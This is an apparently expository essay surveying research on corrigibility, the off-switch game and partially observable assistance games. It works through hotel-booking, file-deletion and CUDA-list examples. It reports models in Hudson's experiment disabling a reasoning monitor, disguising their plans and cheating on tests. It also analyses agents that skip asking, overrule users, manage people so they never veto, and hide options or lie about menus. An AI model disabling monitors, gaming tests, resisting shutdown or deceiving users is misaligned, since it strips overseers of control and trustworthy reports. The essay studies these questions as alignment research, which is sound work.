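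Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts corrections. The agent first gets the ability to refuse updates to its goal at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing them. It then receives a reward for each action as though it had refused:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

Here $i=1$ means the agent accepts updates while taking action $a$, and $i=0$ means it refuses them. $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the total future reward the agent predicts under its original goal $G$ if it takes the action and refuses, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which it receives before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing from changing its goal afterwards and no longer benefits from steering people's updates. Those updates can still change the goal,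 and the agent's actions may affect which ones people send.

An agent transformed in this way has no reason to seek out corrections either. In the parent gridworld, it would start from the even mixture of objectives and walk straight to the money. It would accept a correction if a parent called out to it, but would never go and ask for one. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination that might avoid this, in which an uninfluenceable learner plans as if nobody will change its learning process. That agent would still have reason to go and learn from people, and no reason to stop them from replacing the process if it misbehaves.

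Hudson tested the transformation on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Their context included the information that a monitor was reading their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected plans to cheat. When the goal was simply to pass and the context also showed that the monitor could be disabled, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, because the transformation makes a model accept correction without improving its goal.

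## A booking assistant that can ask before acting

The child in the gridworld could choose its objective because its learning rule let a parent's answer determine that objective. Even if the objective is instead a fact about one person, which the agent cannot change, the agent may still prefer not to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard model for studying when this happens.

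A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to make the outcome as good as possible for the person.

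Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, later illustrated it with a hotel booking. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive room but doesn't know whether she would like it. In one version, Rob thinks the room's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Neth adds a version in which Rob is more confident that she would like it and puts the value between −10 and 90.

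| Rob's belief about the room's value to Alice | Book without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure: −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Confident: −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

When Rob is unsure, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the rooms she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6\times 30=18$. When he is confident, the chance is 90% and the average is 45, so asking is worth $0.9\times 45=40.5$. Asking is better than booking without asking only because Alice stops the bad bookings. Without her check, Rob would make a bad booking 40% of the time when unsure, at an average loss of 20, and 10% of the time when confident, at an average loss of 5.

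Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, if the person always makes the choice that is better for them, deferring is never worse than the robot's best alternative and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. They describe this as exactly analogous to Good's theorem, with the robot learning the sign of $U$ from the person's decision.

The result depends on the person's choice tracking $U$. If lightning operated the off switch, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the expected values of acting and doing nothing, which can't exceed the better of the two. The result doesn't strictly depend on the robot being uncertain about the person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the utility function perfectly could still need an off switch, because the person might know something about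 the world that the robot doesn't. For example, Alice might know that the hotel flooded last week.

### What a question costs

Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence loses no value, but asking a question usually loses at least a little. Let $c$ be the value lost by asking, in the same units as the value of the room. The unsure Rob should ask only if $c$ is below 8, and the confident Rob only if it is below 0.5. If $c$ is 1, only the unsure Rob should ask, even though the room and the question are the same for both.

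Delay can be the best choice when the penalty for asking changes over time. Suppose Alice is in a meeting. Interrupting her reduces the payoff by 12, while waiting until she comes out reduces it by 4, because the price of the room may rise.

| | Interrupt her | Wait, then ask | Book without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure Rob | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Confident Rob | 28.5 | 36.5 | 40 |

Rob waits when unsure and books without asking when confident. Waiting is worthwhile when asking later, including the drawbacks of the delay, is less of a burden than asking now, and the answer is worth more than that burden.

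Alice would want this too if Rob's numbers were right. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the burden of asking from the burden on the person of checking what they are asked about. If the person just trusts the assistant when it asks, the assistant acts as it would have without asking, but with the added burden of asking, so an assistant that always gets a "yes" has good reason to stop asking.

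The danger lies in who sets $c$ and how they set it. A company might penalise its assistant for every question because customers find questions annoying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if messages carry any penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes. The paper recommends that people who value their supervisory role not penalise the robot for messaging them.

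Shutting a robot down may also forfeit its future usefulness. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the assumptions behind the off-switch result, points out that the original game lasts one round, so a robot gives up no later chances to learn or act by letting someone switch it off. Suppose that rejecting the room also switches Rob off for good, and that its later services would be worth $V$ to Alice. If Rob expects her to think only about the room, deferring is worth $0.6(30+V)$ to the unsure Rob and booking is worth $10+V$, so booking is better once $V$ exceeds 20. For the confident Rob, the threshold is only 5. If Alice also counted the later services, she would keep Rob on whenever $U+V$ was positive, and deferring would again be at least as good as booking.

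### Wrong answers

Neth supposes that with probability $\epsilon$ Alice sends a misleading signal, rejecting a room she would like or approving one she wouldn't. This might happen because Rob mishears her, she is lying, or she has deceived herself about what she wants.

For the confident Rob, deferring now has three possible results. Alice likes the room and approves it, with probability $0.9(1-\epsilon)$, for an average of 45. She dislikes it and approves it anyway, with probability $0.1\epsilon$, for an average of −5. Otherwise she rejects it and Rob gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth

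$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\epsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5-41\epsilon.$$

Booking without asking is worth 40, the same as asking first when $\epsilon=0.5/41$, or about 1.2%. If Alice's signals are misleading more often than that, Rob does better by booking without asking.

The same calculation for the unsure Rob gives $18-26\epsilon$ for deferring and 10 for not deferring, so it keeps deferring until about 31% of Alice's signals are misleading. The highest error rate at which Rob still defers is the loss that perfect answers would prevent, divided by the average size of the gain or loss at stake. As Rob becomes more confident, the numerator shrinks towards zero but the denominator doesn't, so for any error rate above zero, Rob stops deferring once it is confident enough.

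The 1.2% figure also depends on Alice being as likely to err about a room worth 80 to her as about one worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that the person lets the action go ahead is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means noisier choices. If Alice's mistakes follow this pattern, the confident Rob should keep deferring until she gets about 8% of its proposals wrong. That is more than six times Neth's figure, so the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Neth's argument survives, since 8% is hardly an implausible error rate for a busy person, and since lying or self-deception needn't be confined to small matters.

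With this model of the person, and a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how sharply approval rises as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the person's approval is more sensitive to the quality of the action. The second is the value that overruling would lose if it were unrelated to $U$. Their example where the second term outweighs the first is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler doesn't know, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

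### Deferring removes an option

Neth's Rob maximises expected utility and updates correctly on what it hears, so it satisfies every assumption Good's theorem makes about how an agent reasons. Yet it turns down Alice's answer, which seems to contradict the theorem.

Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options, so it covers listening, in which Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself. It doesn't cover deferring, which gives Rob information but also takes away a choice, since Rob can no longer book if Alice says no.

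If Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time, deferring is worth 39.68 to the confident Rob, slightly less than booking. Listening is worth 40, the same as booking, because Rob books whatever Alice says. A no from her sharply lowers his estimate of the chance that she would like the room, to about 16%. He still overrules her because a room she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes has a value of only -5, which gives booking an expected value of about 2.8.

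This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the value of information to guarantee control. The theorem gives the agent a reason to hear people out, but it gives a reason to do what they say only if the agent considers their answers reliable enough to change its decision. Neth calls a guarantee that the agent will listen cold comfort. The stakes here are a wasted hotel bill, but Neth also considers a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. An assistant confident enough in that plan, and doubtful enough about people's answers, would go ahead without asking.

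### When someone else has the answer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their model. The robot learns about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

Suppose Rob can read Alice's old hotel reviews, and they reveal exactly what her answer would. For the unsure Rob, reading them and then deciding is worth 18, the same as asking. If asking is any more burdensome than reading, Rob should read. If Alice's answers are also wrong 2% of the time and the reviews are never wrong, the confident Rob gets 40.5 from the reviews and 39.68 from deferring, so it has a reason to use the reviews instead of deferring.

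This makes the incentive especially fragile in a value learner, because the agent is designed to reduce its uncertainty. The gain from asking was 8 for the unsure Rob but only 0.5 for the confident one. If Rob learned Alice's tastes completely, the gain would be zero, and even the smallest downside or error rate would then count against asking.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent at the far end of this process, one that treats its goal as settled and trusts its own competence to carry it out. Such an agent sees a person's power to override it purely as a risk, so it gains from making an override less likely. A goal of promoting human welfare would stop it from harming people, but not from managing them so that they never use their veto. Clark accepts that, under the conditions of the off-switch result, the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal.

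Designers could try to keep the robot unsure on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose. This loss grows with the number of available actions, which is discouraging because the most capable assistants have the most options.

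### When each side knows something

In the hotel example, Alice knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the assistant also has private information. They assume that asking carries no penalty, that the person is perfectly rational and that both want the same thing. They still find cases in which the assistant should sometimes act without asking.

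In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations of version and code are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

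| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A person on version 1.0 can't tell which code they are approving, and the average of +3 and −5 is negative, so they refuse. A person on version 2.0 approves because the average payoff is +2. The expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4=1$.

In a better joint plan, the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. This yields $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$, and no other plan does as well. The legacy code sometimes fails, but that loses only 1, and the plan gains the +3 that the person would have turned down.

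In this plan, the person can also infer from being asked that the code is modern. They couldn't infer this if the assistant asked about everything. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a similar effect. If its assistant asks in every situation, the person learns nothing from the request about which situation they are in, and may stop a good proposal along with a bad one.

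Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, although an assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows. They show this with a variant that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

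If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask every time. The person approves if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

While the person can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, they refuse on both, so asking about type A code leads to a single success, worth 3 across the three versions. Running it without asking would be worth $1-2+3=2$, so the assistant asks. Once the person can identify 1.1, they start approving there, because they can't see which type of code they have and the average of −2 for type A and +3 for type B is positive. Asking about type A code is then worth only $-2+3=1$, while running it without asking is still worth 2. The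 assistant therefore stops asking about type A code, because the person's decisions have improved overall but become worse for that type.

Garber and colleagues check that the effect doesn't depend on the person inferring anything from being asked. It also occurs when the person decides from the version number alone. Giving such a person more information can even lower the joint payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to prefer that they know less.

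Communication solves the problem if the channel can carry enough information. In the original example, the assistant could say which code it has and then always wait, and the pair would earn $(3+5)/4=2$. A narrower channel doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Acting without asking makes the person better off in all these examples. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what the person cares about, in which case maximising it by avoiding the off switch could be a bad trade. They leave open whether games like these are common in practice, but the examples show that better-informed people don't automatically get a more deferential assistant.

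### Whether the assistant should obey

One reply to Neth is that an assistant shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defends this with a model in which a person repeatedly gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. For example, a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who has hit the manual-driving button by accident.

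"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about the person's preferences and then does what seems best. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does strictly better unless the person always gives the best possible order. We would expect this result from Good's theorem, because the second robot hears the order and keeps all its options. Its advantage comes from disobeying, and as it learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the ones that are best for the person.

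All of this depends on the robot's model being correct, and Milli and colleagues also study what happens when it is wrong. In their model, an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot learns the weights. Suppose Rob tracks price and location, but Alice also cares about noise. Rob can't explain some of her orders, so it treats them as mistakes. In simulations with ten options, a robot that was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

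A bad model can make a robot ignore certain orders. If one of three hotels is exactly halfway between the other two on every feature Rob tracks, then one of those two is at least as good, whatever the weights on the features. Rob will therefore never follow an order to book the middle hotel, no matter how often Alice repeats it.

Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this. A robot that adopts whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely should almost always agree with the first order it gets. So it can obey for a trial period, count how often its inference from a single order would have led it to follow that order, and keep obeying if the rate is too low. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't. This method of inference also leads to the same actions when the robot misjudges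 how noisy the person's choices are, but the theoretically optimal method doesn't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

Neth responds that disobedience looks reasonable from outside only if the assistant started with reasonable beliefs. In the hotel example, suppose Alice's value for the room actually lies between −40 and 60, she sends a misleading signal 2% of the time, and a designer has given Rob the confident belief by mistake. Rob calculates that deferring would lose 0.32 and books without asking. The true expected value of booking is 10, while deferring would have been worth 17.48. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences exactly, but now they have to specify a prior over those preferences instead.

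*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had made a related objection by letting the robot's reward function differ from the person's because of a design error (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games). An off switch is most useful when the design is wrong, so a guarantee that assumes a correct design doesn't cover the cases where the switch matters most. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of that work, argues for systems that obey shutdown commands on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

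### Keeping the uncertainty

Benavoli and colleagues defend the uncertainty approach but add a condition on the robot's design. Their robot learns a person's utility from the person's choices between options, which are sometimes wrong when two options are close. They prove that a robot facing such a person will defer only if it tracks its uncertainty about the person's utility. A robot that uses a single best estimate never defers, because by that estimate deferring can only introduce the person's occasional mistakes.

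They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used a single best estimate, which they treat as equivalent to a standard neural network, never deferred. Three robots that approximated the full range of uncertainty all sometimes deferred, and the quality of the approximation made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being roughly Bayesian is much better than ignoring uncertainty.

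This is a useful warning against point estimates, but it doesn't answer Neth. In their model, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. Neth's confident Rob keeps track of its uncertainty and still books without asking.

Benavoli and colleagues also identify an avoidable source of apparent error. If designers force people to choose between options they find incomparable, people will answer inconsistently. The robot will mistake this for irrationality and have less reason to defer. Letting people say they can't choose would remove some of these misleading signals.

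### Deference that doesn't rest on doubt

Several recent proposals make the agent accept shutdown whether or not it expects to learn from it. Hudson's transformation, described earlier, is one. Hudson also describes a 2025 proposal by Elliott Thornley, in which the agent compares only histories of the same length, so it has no reason to give anything up to resist shutdown and run longer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right. The agent has five utility functions, for deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The deference function gives +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself off, and the weights ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh that difference. If only deference and the room mattered, and outcomes ranged from −90 to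 90, a weight of 100 on deference would be enough, because Rob would score 200 points more on deference by waiting than by acting alone, and two bookings can differ by at most 180.

Nayebi proves that, in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, this agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however error-prone the person is. The confident Rob would therefore ask Alice at any error rate. If it could only ask now or not at all, it would also interrupt her meeting and end up with 28.5 instead of 40. Benavoli and colleagues propose a similar ranking in which only shutdown instructions would take absolute priority over the task. Rob could then book without asking, as long as it stopped when told to.

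An agent that always waits isn't necessarily useful. Nayebi shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. To guarantee a benefit, the proof assumes that the person will stop the agent whenever they expect its action to be worse than doing nothing, and that doing nothing is acceptable on average. The guarantee then depends on the person's attention rather than the agent's prior, and the person may not have enough attention to give if the agent asks about everything.

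Researchers also disagree about how much to require. Thornley wants an agent neither to prevent nor to cause the pressing of its off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, since we might want an agent to encourage shutdown if it is about to do something catastrophic. The paper still requires that, in whatever circumstances the designers specify, the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests.

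None of these rules gives the agent a reason to make sure the person's decision is well informed. Nayebi comes closest, with a separate score for honesty, but the agent gets the maximum score as long as it says nothing false, even if it says nothing at all. Rob could propose the expensive hotel, wait for Alice's approval, and never mention the cheaper one next door.

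## An assistant that hides options from its user

Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with exactly the same objective as its user may still do best by hiding things from the user. In one of their examples, it does so to find out what the user prefers. So if Rob kept quiet about the cheaper hotel, his silence alone wouldn't show that his objective differs from Alice's.

Emmons and colleagues extend the assistance game to a world that neither player sees completely, and call the result a partially observable assistance game. In each round, the human and the assistant act, the state changes, and each player receives a separate observation that may reveal only part of the state. As before, they share a reward function that only the human knows. A pair of policies, one for each player, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

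An action counts as observation interference if the assistant could have taken another action with exactly the same effect on the world and the immediate reward, but which would have given the human a more informative observation. "More informative" has Blackwell's meaning, so the human could produce the poorer observation from the richer one by adding noise. Let $O(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the probabilities of what the human observes when the state is $s$ and the assistant takes action $a$. Then $\hat a$ interferes if there is an otherwise equivalent action $a$ and a random function $F$ such that, for every state $s$,

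$$X\sim O(\cdot\mid s,a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(X)\sim O(\cdot\mid s,\hat a),$$

and no random function does the reverse. This must hold whatever the human does at the same time.

The definition of observation interference covers some harmless behaviour, such as an assistant stopping a user from seeing their Linux version a second time when they already know it.

### When the assistant knows nothing extra

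Suppose an assistant working on a remote machine tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The installation works half the time. Logging is off by default, but the assistant can turn it on. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Not running it is worth 0.

Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user doesn't run it. With a log, the user runs it only when it will work, which gives an expected value of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log may show that its installation failed. Training on users' ratings, by contrast, can give a system a reason to hide such errors.

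Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant observes nothing that the human doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference. The proof resembles Good's. If the assistant interferes in an optimal pair, it can give the human the richer observation instead. The human can then add the missing noise and act exactly as before, so the pair does just as well. The human knows when to add the noise because they know everything the assistant based its choice on.

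### Deleting options to pass on a fact

This proof fails when the assistant has private information. In the main example, a user asks for a list of the CUDA versions they could install. Up to ten are available, but only some work with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which ones. The assistant can't send messages, but it can delete entries from the list. Installing a version that works is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

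If the list has six versions and two of them work, a user who sees all six succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant deletes the four that don't work, the user always succeeds. Of the assistant's 1,024 ways to handle the list, one leaves it alone and the other 1,023 count as interference. Every optimal pair of policies involves interference. The user doesn't need to know about the deletions, because they can treat the list as complete and install any version on it.

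Here the assistant reveals which versions work by what it leaves on the list, just as in the file-deletion game it revealed which code it had by whether it asked for permission.

### Single actions and whole policies

A user could do better with a shorter list, which seems to contradict Good's theorem. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by considering what the user knows about the assistant's policy. If the user knows only that the assistant has deleted four entries, the short list contains just part of the information in the full one. If they know that the assistant deletes incompatible versions, they can also infer from the short list that the remaining versions are compatible. But they no longer learn which incompatible versions were available, so neither list is a garbling of the other.

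This leads to a second definition, under which a policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the world and the reward but would give more information to a human who knew which policy the assistant was following. Deleting the incompatible versions counts as interference when judged as a single action, but not when judged as a policy. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this second sense.

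The proof again replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one and has the human add noise. But there are infinitely many policies, so there might always be a more informative one. Among the assistant's policies that belong to optimal pairs, the proof therefore picks the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, as measured by entropy. A more informative policy would leave the human less uncertain, so none can exist.

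The resulting policy needn't look honest. Suppose a thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and above zero when it is warm, and the assistant can overwrite the reading. The human may be least uncertain if the assistant always replaces the reading with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement destroys a genuine reading, but a human who knows the policy learns more from the false readings than from the genuine ones. Under the second definition, an assistant can also interfere by doing nothing. If it knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the user would reveal this without changing anything else, so not trying it counts as interference.

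Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Interference makes them less certain but not systematically wrong. The same is true of a human who is unsure of the policy but has accurate probabilities over the possible policies.

The assistant has no need to delete anything if it can tell the user everything it observes without any drawback. It can say which versions work and leave the list alone. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

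### A false menu that reveals a preference

Sometimes the assistant needs to learn something that only the user knows. Suppose a user must choose between two machines on a computing cluster. Each machine is optimised either for graphics processors (GPUs) or for ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are from either Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. It sees which machine the user picks, and later has to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the user. Getting the first choice right is worth 1 and getting the later one right is worth 10.

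Sometimes the first two machines are both CPU machines. If the assistant describes them correctly, the user picks their favourite brand, which is worth 1 but doesn't reveal whether they prefer GPUs. If both preferences are equally likely, the assistant then has an even chance of getting the later choice right, for an expected total of 6. If the assistant instead falsely describes one of the machines as a GPU machine, the user's choice reveals which type they prefer, so the assistant gets the later choice right. The total is then at least 10, even if the user ends up with the wrong brand.

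Of these examples, this one comes closest to steering evidence about the assistant's own objective, because the assistant is trying to satisfy the user's preference. But the learning rule isn't riggable. The preference existed before the assistant wrote the menu, and the menu can't change it. The assistant also can't expect to shift its own belief towards GPUs or CPUs. It benefits only because the user's choice becomes more informative, which is the one incentive to influence data that Everitt and colleagues found in direct learners. A designer could therefore make the learning rule uninfluenceable and still have an assistant that lies about machines.

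Because the assistant has no private information in this example, there is also an optimal pair without interference, but it requires an odd strategy from the user. When both machines are CPU machines, the user would have to ignore the brands and use their choice as a code, for example by picking the first machine if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs. Nobody would do this without agreeing on it beforehand. Emmons and colleagues therefore consider a user who takes the best machine on offer whenever the choice has no effect on the state of the world. With such a user, every optimal pair involves interference, both as a single action and as a policy.

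Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the user has the missing information. If both can send messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the user takes the menu at face value and picks the machine they like best, and the assistant doesn't hide any options.

Asking the user seems much simpler. Emmons and colleagues agree for a single decision, but say that asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome. I don't think their example supports that objection, since asking "GPU or CPU?" once would reveal as much as the false menu and help with just as many later decisions. A false menu is better only if people can't or won't say what they want, or if their choices are more reliable than their answers.

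### A summary that prevents mistakes

If the user makes mistakes, the assistant may do better by hiding information even when neither has private information. Emmons and colleagues model these mistakes with Boltzmann rationality, as in the off-switch game. Under this model, people err mostly when the options look close in value. Here a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes, whereas in the off-switch formula it means more.

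A user has to run a command with one of two flags (optional settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which tells the user which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary that tells them only which is better. After reading the summary, the user values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. With $\beta=1$, the results are:

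| What the user reads | Apparent value of the better flag | Chance of picking the worse flag | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is large | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the difference is small | 1 | 27% | 0.73 |

The two manual rows average 3.86, slightly less than the 3.93 from the summary. The manual nearly eliminates mistakes when the difference is large, but those were already rare, and it makes mistakes much more common when the difference is small.

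Emmons and colleagues explain that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't depend on its length. The user makes more mistakes only because the two flags look closer in value. A real person who had just read that one flag was slightly better would probably use it, so the example depends heavily on this model of how users make mistakes.

Oddly, the model also implies that a less accurate user should get the manual. At $\beta=0.5$, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. The summary is better only when $\beta$ is above about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the extra information concerns only how much better the best option is. If the information could change which option is best, a sufficiently accurate user should always get it.

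### Hiding products from a shopper

A simulation combines the user's mistakes with the assistant's private information. Each of five products has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of the products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the user picks from the rest, usually favouring those with a high first quality. The assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest second quality, treating any second quality it can't see as 0.5.

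Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They first let the assistant see the second quality of two products and varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. The expected values for a user who picks at random and one who always picks the highest first quality follow directly from the rules:

| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the highest first quality |
|---|---|---|
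| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

The assistant should hide four products from a random user, which amounts to choosing for them, but only one from a careful user, because hiding more would waste what the user can see. Hiding that one product gains only 0.019. If the assistant could tell the careful user the two qualities it knows, the expected value would be about 1.40, so hiding a product gains less than a third of what telling the user would.

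Emmons and colleagues then varied how many second qualities the assistant could see. When it saw none, each additional hidden product made the result worse. The more it saw, the more products it had reason to hide, although hiding too many still wasted the user's information. Emmons and colleagues expect people to see less and less of what their assistants do, which in this model would strengthen the incentive to interfere.

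### Information among several agents

Economists have long known that information can hurt people who interact, but their standard examples involve conflicting interests. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a game in which two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they make the same guess, each gets $2. If their guesses differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player guesses the opposite of the first, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both guess correctly and each gets only $2.

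Information can also hurt only the player who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product. Suppose production is free and the price is 12 minus the total output. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units and earns 18. The second can then do no better than make 3 units and earn 9, which is less than it earned without the information.

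Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that such comparisons are misleading because they involve two different games. The first firm makes 6 units only because it knows the second will be watching. If it didn't expect this, it would make 4, and the second firm would still earn 16. Neyman shows that when both situations are part of one larger game and only one player's information improves, that player can't end up worse off.

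Conflict can also make public information unwelcome. *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people who trade claims on a future harvest of unknown size. Someone who secretly learns the outcome can profit from those who don't know it. If everyone learns it and can only trade, the group as a whole gains nothing. When people have different holdings, cautious traders would pay to keep the outcome secret until they had traded, because they can't insure each other against an outcome they already know. If they can also change what they produce, the information becomes useful to the group.

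Someone outside the game can exploit these effects. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", an outsider who knows something relevant to the players. By choosing what to tell them, the maven can make certain outcomes the only equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing strategy alone. An assistant that advised two people with opposing interests could be in the same position. Emmons and colleagues study only one human and one assistant.

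*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies games in which more information never hurts any player. In these games, one combination of payoffs that is feasible with the better information is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information is better for any player. The card game fails this condition because one player can get $6 only if the other gets nothing. Games with a shared reward always satisfy it.

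Bassan and colleagues consider games in which everyone acts once, at the same time, so no player can affect what another sees. In the version-list example, the assistant acts first and can pass its information to the user only by deleting entries. This removes some of the user's information, but the user gains more useful information from the assistant.

### Whether a helpful motive is enough

All the interference in these examples benefits the user, and Emmons and colleagues suggest that not all interference is bad. They propose that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

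But the examples count only how well the task goes, and give no value to knowing what was on the original list or getting a true description of a machine. If the user minded the false menu enough to count it as a loss of 6, the assistant would do better to be honest. No fixed penalty would rule out lying in general, though, because the same preference might matter for hundreds of later decisions, whose combined value could outweigh the penalty. An agent such as Nayebi's, which puts honesty ahead of its task, wouldn't write the false menu, but it might still shorten a list without comment.

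Disclosure works well for the list, because the assistant can label it "compatible versions" and let the user open the full list. It can also attach the manual to the summary. It could even warn the user that some menus are false, and the user would still have reason to pick the type they prefer, since any particular menu might be true. But an assistant that can give this warning can also ask the user what they prefer.

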